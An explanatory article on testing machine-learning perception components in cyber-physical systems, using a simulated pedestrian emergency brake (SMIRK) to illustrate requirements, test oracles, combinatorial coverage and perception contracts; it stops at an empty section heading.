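# Testing machine-learning components in cyber-physical systems with methods from software testing

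## What software testing assumes and what a trained component changes

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers have long relied on it for cyber-physical systems such as cars, aircraft, trains and robots, in which software senses and acts on the physical world, so that its outputs change its later inputs. For most of these systems' history, people wrote all of the software line by line. Many now contain a trained component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical one takes in a camera image and outputs a list of the objects in it. Testing methods were developed for written code, and the effort to adapt them to trained components is fairly young. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, surveyed the field up to June 2019 and found that 85% of its papers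 had appeared since 2016.

### An emergency brake for pedestrians

An automatic emergency brake is a convenient example because it is small and has an obvious purpose. A radar reports objects ahead of the car, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and ordinary code operates the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete system of this kind, called SMIRK, with its source code, images and test results. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, is deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

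When the radar picks up an object, a short piece of code computes the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the result is below four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network from the widely used YOLO family. The detector outputs a rectangle around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second trained network, the anomaly detector, then rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. Finally, hand-written rules check that the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in the air. If the detection passes these checks, the system brakes fully.

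The system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. Either error can be fatal, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, whereas they have no chance to counteract a sudden stop.

The detector is therefore part of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Braking slows the car, which changes the next radar reading and the next image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) traces this path from sensors through neural perception to physical action. Information can disappear or change at every boundary along the path, so a good score for the model does not establish that the system is safe. For example, in one of SMIRK's simulated scenarios, a pedestrian started 20 m from the car and ran towards it while the car drove at 16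 m/s. The detector recognised the pedestrian in the first image it received and the brake command followed at once, but the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s, so the cause of the failure was outside the detector.

### How engineers test written code

SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of test cases, chosen from a usually infinite set of possible executions. A test case consists of inputs, the conditions under which the program runs, and the expected result. For the time-to-collision code, one test case might be an object 39 m away with the gap closing at 10 m/s. The expected result is 3.9 seconds, so the image should go to the detector. Another might be an object 40 m away at the same closing speed, which gives exactly 4.0 seconds and should trigger nothing,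 because the rule is "below four". The second case checks for a common programming mistake, typing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

The test oracle is the means of judging whether the output is correct. Here it is a division that a tester can do by hand. In other cases it is a second program, a written rule, or a person who looks at the result.

A finite set of tests can't cover infinitely many possible inputs, so the tester also needs an adequacy criterion, a rule that says when a set of tests is thorough enough. A common one is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every outcome of every decision in the code at least once. The two cases above achieve that for the four-second rule. For another, the tester plants faults on purpose, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and counts how many the tests detect. Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use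 of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, treats both as indicators of how likely a set of tests is to reveal faulty behaviour, though neither proves that the program is correct.

Testing proceeds at several levels. A unit test exercises one function or class alone. An integration test checks that parts fit together, for example that the radar code and the brake code both measure distance in metres. A system test runs the whole product. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) uses the same levels for systems with trained components and puts model testing at the lowest. Testing in this order saves effort because unit tests catch simple mistakes before the more demanding system test. But Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, note that even classical practice does not assume that correct parts make a correct whole.

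### How a trained component comes about

To make a detector, developers collect images and label each one with the right answer, here a rectangle around the pedestrian. They choose a network architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations but leaves millions of numbers, called parameters, to be set. A training program repeatedly runs the network on the images, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, and its training went through the data ten times. In conventional software a person turns requirements into decision logic, but according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm derives a trained component's logic from data, and people find the result hard to read.

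Developers divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters and validation data to choose the settings that training does not fix. They hold back the test data until the model is ready, then use it to represent future inputs.

Borg and colleagues kept the data for development, testing and independent verification strictly separate. Their simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five geometric shapes. Images of three figures and the cylinder were used for development, roughly 80% of them for training and the rest for validation. The developers ran their own tests on images of two other figures, plus the sphere and the cone. Engineers from outside the model's development did an independent check on a separate verification set, which contained the last three figures, including the only child, plus the cube and the pyramid. The developers also kept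 all images from one video sequence in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and splitting them between sets would inflate the score. They used the validation images to choose 0.448 as the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian.

### Five assumptions behind code testing

A few dozen small tests can justify confidence in a large program only if certain things hold. Five of them matter here.

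1. A specification exists. The tester can look up or work out what the program must do for any given input, as with the four-second rule. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers supply labelled examples in place of a definition, and the required output for every other image stays unwritten.

2. Inputs handled by the same code behave alike. If the time-to-collision code is right for an object at 39 m it is almost certainly right at 38 m, because the same lines run, and so one test can stand for thousands. Every camera image runs through the same layers of arithmetic, whether the detector gets it right or wrong, so sharing code tells the tester very little.

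3. A failure points to a removable defect. Engineers distinguish the failure, which is the wrong behaviour they observe, from the fault, which is the mistake in the program that causes it, and debugging leads from one to the other. A missed pedestrian results from millions of parameters acting together, and Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, conclude that a trained model has no equivalent of a fault.

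4. A repair is local. A programmer who corrects the comparison in the four-second rule changes one line, and the structure of the program shows which other parts depend on it. Retraining can shift every parameter at once, so a detector that now finds the missed pedestrian may lose others that it used to find.

5. A test can be repeated. The same input gives the same result, which lets an engineer reproduce a failure and later confirm that it has gone. Training usually involves random choices that produce a somewhat different model each time, and a physical test never presents exactly the same light, road and pedestrian twice.

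These assumptions are idealisations even for ordinary code. Programs that do several things at once can give different results on identical runs, and testers have long had methods for this. The last assumption also holds better for trained components than some accounts suggest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list non-determinism, where the same inputs give different outcomes over multiple runs, among the main difficulties. That is too strong for a finished detector like SMIRK's, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the same image gives the same output apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The variation comes from retraining and from the rest of the loop (the timing of the images, the simulator and the weather).

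The second and third assumptions are connected. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that around any image the model gets wrong there are many almost identical images that it also gets wrong, so a hundred failures may all come from one weakness. The model therefore often treats neighbouring inputs alike, but the tester cannot tell from the code where the neighbourhood ends, and Jöckel and colleagues warn that small changes in an input can produce large changes in the output. They also observe that machine-learning practice tolerates errors as long as their share stays within a statistical limit. SMIRK's requirements, for example, allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, an error rate that engineers would not accept in a time-to-collision function.

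### Three places where a fault can lie

The five difficulties affect some parts of the system more than others. Much of SMIRK is ordinary code: the time-to-collision calculation, the plausibility rules, the brake command, and the steps that prepare an image for the detector. Conventional tests apply fully to this code. If the preparation code swapped the red and blue values of each pixel, a unit test with a three-pixel image would catch the mistake, and a programmer could fix it by changing one line. SMIRK's developers maintain a suite of unit tests for this purpose, and it would be a mistake to neglect these tests to focus on the network.

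Zhang and colleagues also locate possible bugs in the training data, the program that runs the training, and the software library underneath it. The last two are code too, but a training program can finish without any error message and still produce a poor model. Borg and colleagues wrote automatic checks on the data to confirm that every rectangle lies inside its image, that pedestrians appear at the full range of distances, and that colours match a daylight scene. Such checks catch human slips but are less help with what nobody thought to include. A simulated road contains only what the developers put there, so SMIRK's detector had very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. The developers had to add images of cylinders before it could tell people from simple shapes.

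Learned behaviour can be wrong even when the code and labels are correct. In the developers' own tests, the detector produced 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 m, a rate of 0.42% against a permitted 0.1%. Nearly all of them were cones and spheres. The anomaly detector cut the number to 13, which appears to meet the limit.

In the verification images, the anomaly detector raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927 by rejecting real pedestrians as unfamiliar. According to the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the only adult man in that data, a construction worker, presumably because his clothes looked least like anything in the training images. The system still met its 7% limit, and its code may have been entirely correct.

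A similar division appears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a technical specification that applies the existing international standards for software testing to AI systems. The draft lists common test types, then specialist ones for data quality and for AI models. The three are harder to separate in a running product because, as *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) points out, a model's defects mix with ordinary software defects once developers have built it into an application. A driver whose car fails to detect a pedestrian can't tell which kind of defect was responsible.

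### Two meanings of "testing"

People who train models and people who test software use the same word for different activities. In machine learning, testing usually means measuring accuracy on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity of interest as

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's answer for input $x$, $c(x)$ is the true answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of future inputs. Nobody has the future inputs, so developers take $m$ labelled test examples and compute the share that the model gets right:

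$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{k}{m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples for which the model's answer matches the label. The second number estimates the first only if the examples resemble what the system will encounter in use. This is hard to ensure, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

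In software engineering, testing means looking for failures. A tester deliberately picks difficult inputs and considers a test successful when it exposes a failure. Jöckel and colleagues try to avoid a conflict over terms by calling the search for weak points "analysis" and reserving "testing" for quantitative evidence from representative data, but most of the software-testing literature does not use these terms this way.

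Software engineers keep a test that once failed and run it again after every change. A held-out data set, however, loses its value as a measurement once developers have used its results to improve the model. Jöckel and colleagues therefore call for a new data set whenever a model fails and developers have to build another model.

Wotawa argues that evaluation on separate examples is not good enough to replace further testing, and SMIRK's results support this. Before anomaly detection was applied, SMIRK's pedestrian detector found 97.9% of all pedestrians in the verification images, but only 84% in images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame while entering or leaving the camera's view. Those images make up about half a percent of the set, so they barely affect the average. The detector missed 165 pedestrians in them, and it also missed 165 in total within 50 m, so the pedestrians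 it missed at close range were very probably the ones only partly in view. Borg and colleagues found this because they had decided in advance to score that group separately.

Searching for failures can expose a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the system would fail in use. If a tester picks a hundred images of half-visible pedestrians and the detector misses thirty, that 30% miss rate doesn't estimate how often the brake would fail on the road.

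## Writing requirements that a trained component can be tested against

Testers need a written requirement for the detector before they can test it. One line was enough for the time-to-collision code. "Detect pedestrians" is also one line, but it does not specify the correct output for a given image, the maximum distance at which the detector must detect a pedestrian, or how many misses are acceptable.

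### Why "detect pedestrians" is not a specification

A complete specification of SMIRK's detector would have to divide all possible arrangements of about 361,000 pixels (752 by 480) into those that show a pedestrian and those that don't. A rule such as "a pedestrian has a head above a torso" would require a definition of "head" in terms of pixels, which is no easier to write than one of "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this as a grounding problem, in which the words in the rule also lack a complete definition.

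*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for cars, suggested that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". It recommended relaxing the requirement for a complete specification, asking for partial specifications where possible, and specifying the training set. SMIRK's rule that a pedestrian is not in the air is a partial specification, because it excludes some wrong answers without defining the right one.

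Engineers cannot choose millions of parameters by hand, but they can choose the training examples, so *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats training data as a large, indirect part of the design specification. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that unrepresentative data make the specification incomplete. For example, if no training image shows a person with an umbrella, the data do not specify how the detector should handle one.

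Examples are a weak specification, and a wrong label amounts to a wrong requirement. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), it is also unclear how to express this implicit specification in a rigorous language.

Developers can, however, write precise requirements for the data, and Borg and colleagues wrote roughly twenty. Their images had to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, at all speeds from 0 to 15 km/h, and both partly hidden and in full view. Each labelled rectangle had to contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that would contain them. Many companies have no such requirements. Four practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported a lack of guidelines for selecting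 training data, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) notes that specifications for labels are often missing too.

### From a hazard to a requirement

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that engineers derive each trained component's safety requirements from how it could contribute to a hazard in the whole system. SMIRK's one system-level safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To avoid missed pedestrians, the detector must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds. The anomaly detector is there to prevent ghost braking, where the system brakes although no such collision is imminent.

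The next step is to define the ODD, because a sensible limit depends on the speeds and weather it applies to. The term comes from the car industry. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it is still used loosely, for anything from the conditions engineers would ideally expect to those they can actually specify. SMIRK's full ODD includes asphalt with clear lane markings, overhead sun, headlights off, clean sensors, and a pedestrian who stands still or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

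These conditions describe the road, but the detector receives pixels, so the limits of the ODD do not always match the limits of what the detector can handle. SMIRK's ODD excludes a low sun, for example, but a pale coat against a pale road can be just as hard to see at noon. One way to connect operating conditions to detector performance is to name the conditions under which each performance requirement must hold. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 m away, under every condition on a numbered list. A tester can work through that list, although choosing samples from the ODD is a separate problem.

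### How far away detection must begin

Suppose that the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and brakes at 8 m/s². Half a second passes between the decision to brake and full braking. The stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 7 + 12 = 19 \text{ m}$$

A single detection could be a mistake, so suppose also that the software brakes only after three consecutive detections. At 10 images a second this takes 0.3 s, and the car travels another 4 m in that time. Detection must therefore begin while the pedestrian is still about 23 m away. The requirement could read: "In all conditions within the ODD, the detector shall report a pedestrian in the car's path in three consecutive images before the distance falls below 19 m."

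The distance depends on the ODD. A pedestrian who runs towards the car at 4 m/s, the fastest pace in SMIRK's data, covers about 10 m before the car stops, which raises the distance to 33 m. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the distance is 39 m even for a pedestrian who is only crossing the road.

The tolerated error rate in turn depends on the distance at which the detector can first recognise the pedestrian. If the detector misses 7% of images at random, the chance of three detections in a row from three images is 0.93³, or about 80%. A detector that can first recognise the pedestrian at 23 m gets only three images before it is too late to stop, so it would fail about one time in five. At 27 m it gets six images, and the chance of failure falls to about 3%. At 32 m it gets nine, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

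SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. Its developers took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in a guidance document and then checked that it was adequate for SMIRK, rather than calculating it from a safety target. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in proposals for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. The proposals lacked an argument connecting the vehicle's safety requirements to the component's performance requirements.

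Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, supplies such a calculation for an aircraft that is taxiing. A camera looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows the trained component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six contain a detection, so it takes seven misses to cause a failure. If each image has the same probability $p$ of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

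$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the permitted 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. A detector that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough if the misses are independent.

Misses in successive images of the same sign are not independent, because the images look much alike. Pai accepts this and uses the independence assumption only to set the requirement, not to verify that the detector meets it. The assumption can greatly understate how often the component fails. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the detector misses them in all 12 images, and it never misses any other sign. Its miss rate per image is 1%, far below the limit, but the component fails on 1% of signs, 50 times as often as permitted. Testers therefore also have to count failures over whole approaches, and Pai keeps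 a separate requirement for that.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

An average over a test set can hide weak spots, as it did with SMIRK's half-visible pedestrians. It also gives a pedestrian at 75 m the same weight as one at 20 m, and it doesn't show whether misses occur singly or in a row.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, encountered these problems in a simulated pedestrian brake much like SMIRK. With weather and clothing held fixed, their detector recognised adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brake. A larger network from the same YOLO family raised mean average precision, a standard summary score for object detectors, from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late to meet its requirement when the pedestrian was close. They attribute this to the larger network's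 computing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That explanation is doubtful, since a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra time.

### Limits taken from human eyesight

If the ODD includes frost or fog, the requirements must specify how much of it the detector has to handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human performance to set this limit. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's.

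Hu and colleagues first defined a scale for the size of a change to an image. A change scores 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the image. Any other change scores 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives. The researchers then altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and asked about 2,000 online participants whether each picture contained a car. Each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison with a network fairer. Each type of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. The researchers set the limit at the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals.

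For frost, this produced two requirements. With changes of up to 0.84 on the scale, the model must be at least as accurate as on the original images. With changes of up to 0.91, it must keep its original answer as often as it does when the image has barely changed. The second requirement needs no labels, because the tester only compares the model's outputs with each other.

None of the 13 trained image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small. Under frost, for example, the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet50 fell from 99.6% to 99.1%. On a second data set of small, blurry images, some models lost far more accuracy, up to eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

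The limits apply only to the kind of images used to set them. On the blurry images, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A pedestrian detector would need a new experiment with road images, in which people locate pedestrians instead of answering yes or no about cars. A detector that matches human eyesight can also still be unsafe. In fog so thick that nobody can see a pedestrian at 23 m, the method sets no requirement for the detector, but a car at 50 km/h still needs those 23 m to stop. The developers would have to lower the speed limit for fog in the ODD or exclude fog altogether.

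### Requirements besides correct detection

The detector also has to produce its output in time on the car's own computer. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) list such properties so that model developers and system engineers can agree on what to test. They collected 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two studies, sorted them by meaning into 80 groups, and kept the 44 groups that four team members judged testable on the component alone. Further merging and discussion reduced these to 30 attributes in seven categories, including robustness, response time, repeatability and ease of retraining.

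Separating the component from the system is useful when different teams build them. Co-existence, for example, means a product can share a computer with other software without harming that software. A model developer cannot test this alone, but the system engineer can turn it into limits on memory and response time, which the developer can test. One requirement of this type is that SMIRK's detector must process at least 10 images a second.

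Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners about the list. Asked which properties people test or should test, the practitioners named accuracy and similar measures most often by far. All 22 agreed that considering more attributes would reveal a wider range of problems before release. This supports the list's relevance, but it is the opinion of a small group, more than half of whom had done no more than read about quality attributes. The survey did not measure whether teams that use the list find more problems.

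### Contracts for a perception component

A component's contract lists the assumptions it operates under and what its output must guarantee when those assumptions hold. The detector's contract might assume daylight, a clean lens and 10 images a second, and guarantee three consecutive detections before the distance falls to 19 m. The braking code's contract then assumes those detections and guarantees that the car stops within 19 m. Zheng and colleagues recommend that contracts also cover uncertainty, so that a detector reports "unknown" when its assumptions fail instead of passing on a guess as fact.

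If engineers know what the system must achieve and what the controller can do, they can calculate what remains for the detector. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool for this, with the example of a car that approaches a crosswalk at distance $d$, between 1 and 10 units. The system must behave safely towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$. An analysis of the controller shows that it achieves at least $1.58r - 0.622$, where $r$ is the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. The detector is good enough if the second expression is at least as large as the first, which gives

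$$r \geq 1.02 - 0.063d$$

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 70% at distance 5. The numbers are only illustrative (the system requirement falls to zero at distance 10), but the result is a required detection rate for every distance instead of one average.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a stricter form called a perception contract. For each true state $x$ of the car and its surroundings, the contract defines a set $M(x)$ of outputs that the perception component may give. If the car ahead is 40 m away, for instance, the set might contain all estimates from 36 to 44 m. The contract has to meet two conditions:

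- Conformance: the component's actual output lies in $M(x)$ for every state and environment that the contract covers.
- Correctness: whichever output in $M(x)$ the controller receives, its response keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion because the proof involves no images. Conformance depends on how the real network behaves in every kind of light and weather, so in practice they have to test conformance on data.

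Miao and colleagues tested the idea in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where perception errors had led to unsafe behaviour. Their method uses a contract in reverse. A model trained on past data estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance, the condition they had no way to prove.

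### Can the requirements ever be complete?

One objection to all these methods is that a list of conditions still cannot cover everything a camera may see. Bennaceur and colleagues accept this and say that writing a complete specification in advance is unrealistic. They use a standard formula from requirements engineering, $D, S \models R$, which means that if the assumptions $D$ about the environment hold, a system that behaves as described in $S$ satisfies the requirements $R$. With a trained component, $D$ is never complete. Their detector consistently missed children in moderate fog, a condition they considered realistic but had not properly addressed in their assumptions.

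The usual reply is that $R$ can be precise even if nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements refer to objects, positions and times. Checking that "the car never touches a pedestrian while it is moving" requires only the positions and the car's speed, which a simulator provides exactly. Engineers can write this requirement in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time, so a test of the whole brake clearly passes or fails.

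This answers the objection for tests of the whole system, but less well for tests of the detector. A collision shows that the system failed, but not which images the detector should have got right. People still have to decide who counts as a pedestrian. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude a person who has fallen on the road.

Developers can also use the assumptions to evade a requirement. After a failure in fog, the framework of Bennaceur and colleagues allows them to improve the system, refine the requirement, or revise the assumptions, which may mean excluding fog from the ODD. Excluding fog removes the failed test from the record, but it protects people only if the car can recognise fog and respond, for example by slowing down.

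## Choosing the test inputs

Once the detector has a written requirement, testers must decide which images to test it on. Suppose SMIRK's developers want to extend its ODD, which allows only clear daylight, to other light and weather. Software testers have long used methods to pick a few inputs from a vast range, and these work for the detector with varying success.

### Partitions and boundaries

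In equivalence partitioning, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups whose members the program should treat alike and takes at least one test from each group. The time-to-collision code has two obvious groups, times below four seconds and times of four seconds or more. Boundary-value testing adds inputs on and just beside the boundary, like the earlier test cases at 3.9 and 4.0 seconds.

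Testers can partition an ODD in the same way. They might split weather into clear, rain, fog and snow, and clothing into dark, pale, bright and patterned. Distance is continuous, so they cut it into bands, such as those around 20, 40, 60 and 80 m. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, warn that covering every group gives no strong assurance of finding all the faults, even in an ordinary program.

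The stated limits of the ODD, such as a car at 70 km/h or a pedestrian at 15 km/h, make good boundary tests for the code around the detector. Testers cannot tell from the detector's code where its behaviour changes, so Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, looked for the border in the network's output. They count a test case as close to the border if the network's confidence falls within a chosen middle range, and they want test sets to contain many such cases, spread evenly over the classes. For SMIRK, these would be images that score close to the 0.448 threshold. Retraining moves the border, so testers would have to choose the images again for each new version.

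Two well-known image classifiers that did well on standard test sets lost more than 70% of their accuracy on cases that Mani and colleagues chose by these rules. This result is not an estimate of their accuracy in use, because the rules favour cases the network is unsure about. The rules can also miss the worst errors, such as a detector giving a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.01, because such images are far from the border.

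### Combinations of conditions

A detector may find pedestrians at dusk and pedestrians in dark clothing but miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and real ODDs have many more attributes. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every combination of values for any *t* attributes appear in at least one test. With *t* = 2, the tests have to cover every pair of values from different attributes.

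The case for a small *t* comes from studies of software failures at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a typical example, a device fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, so testing that pair would expose the fault. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) reports that, in 15 years of recalled medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Data from browsers, servers, databases and other software showed a similar pattern, and no failure involved more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule. If no failure needs more than *t* factors, then testing all *t*-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. The rule is empirical, and an older summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions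 Involved in Software Failures*, described the data as "certainly not conclusive".

For $n$ attributes with $v$ values each, the number of combinations to cover is

$$\binom{n}{t} v^t$$

which gives 10 × 16 = 160 pairs for five attributes with four values. Each test sets all five attributes and therefore covers 10 pairs at once, so 16 tests are enough if no pair occurs twice. The following set achieves this. Each cell is one test, with the light on the left, the weather at the top, and the pedestrian's clothing, distance and movement inside.

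| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | dark, 20 m, still | pale, 40 m, crossing | bright, 60 m, approaching | patterned, 80 m, receding |
| **Dusk** | pale, 60 m, receding | dark, 80 m, approaching | patterned, 20 m, crossing | bright, 40 m, still |
| **Night, street lamps** | bright, 80 m, crossing | patterned, 60 m, still | dark, 40 m, receding | pale, 20 m, approaching |
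| **Night, unlit** | patterned, 40 m, approaching | bright, 20 m, receding | pale, 80 m, still | dark, 60 m, crossing |

For any two attributes, each pair of values occurs in exactly one test. For instance, dark clothing on an unlit road appears only at 60 m in snow. If the detector fails on this combination only when the pedestrian is 20 m away, the tests won't reveal the failure. They cover 160 of the 640 possible triples of values, and covering all of them takes 64 tests.

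The guarantee also depends on how testers define the attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about pictures. If "thick fog" is one value of the weather attribute, a pairwise set must include thick fog at 60 m. If the type of weather and its intensity are separate attributes, thick fog at 60 m combines three values, and a pairwise set may leave it out.

Engineers who choose tests by judgement also tend to miss some combinations of values. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a NASA spacecraft whose nearly 7,500 tests missed some pairs of values. At the train manufacturer Bombardier, hand-written tests covered on average 78.6% of pairs and 57% of triples.

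### Why one test per cell is not enough

NIST's evidence comes from hand-written software, where a combination that triggers a fault usually triggers it every time. Engineers tracing a failure can therefore rule out any combination that also occurs in a passing test. They can't do this with the detector, because two images of a pedestrian in dark clothing, at dusk, in rain, at 80 m still differ in posture, background and many other details.

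Suppose that the detector misses 10% of the images in one cell. A single random image from that cell then passes 90% of the time. The number of images $n$ needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss follows from

$$1 - 0.9^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

so the tester needs 29. For the 16 cells in the table that makes 464 images, and for all 1,024 combinations nearly 30,000. With one image per cell, a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in every condition would pass all 16 tests about 19% of the time. The 29 images must also be independent, so consecutive frames of one video count for little more than one test. Even then, 29 images only make it likely that a miss will show up, and estimating the miss rate takes more.

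Testers could divide the cells further, by posture or background, until the images in each are alike. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adapts the usual rule for when to stop dividing. In ordinary partition testing, the tester stops when any two inputs in a cell are equally suitable for detecting a given error. With a trained component, the tester would stop when the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically. Even with a uniform failure rate of 10%, each cell would need 29 images, so finer cells mean more tests.

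### Combinations missing from the training data

The same counting can show where a data set has gaps. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage. If $S^t$ is the set of *t*-way combinations in the training data and $T^t$ the set in the test data, then

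$$\text{SDCC}^t(T, S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

This is the share of combinations in the test data that never occur in the training data. It is 0 if the training data contain all of them and 1 if they contain none.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure, and Kuhn illustrates it with two sets of satellite images that may or may not contain an aeroplane. One set had 21,151 images of Southern California and the other had 10,849 of Northern California. A model trained on the southern set lost accuracy on the northern one, while a model trained on the northern set did just as well on the southern one. This is surprising because the southern set was larger, and more training data usually help. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three values each and compared the pairs of feature values found in each set. About 12% of the pairs in the northern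 images were absent from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were absent from the northern ones, so the northern set was more varied in this respect. This is a single comparison of two data sets, and Kuhn says the link between such differences and accuracy needs much more study.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which region it falls into when a second network compresses it. They then separated the rotated images whose pairs of attribute values all occurred in the upright data from those with at least one new pair. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network recognised 76% of the first group and 51% of the second. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49% and 18%.

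Images with new pairs tended to be harder for the network, but it also got about half of the images with familiar pairs wrong at 45 degrees. The result also depended on the choice of attributes. The researchers found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the compressed-image regions, the only attribute sensitive to rotation. Similarly, if a team described its road images only by light, weather, clothing and distance, coverage would not reveal that a detector fails when a pedestrian carries an umbrella.

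### Rare conditions and actual use

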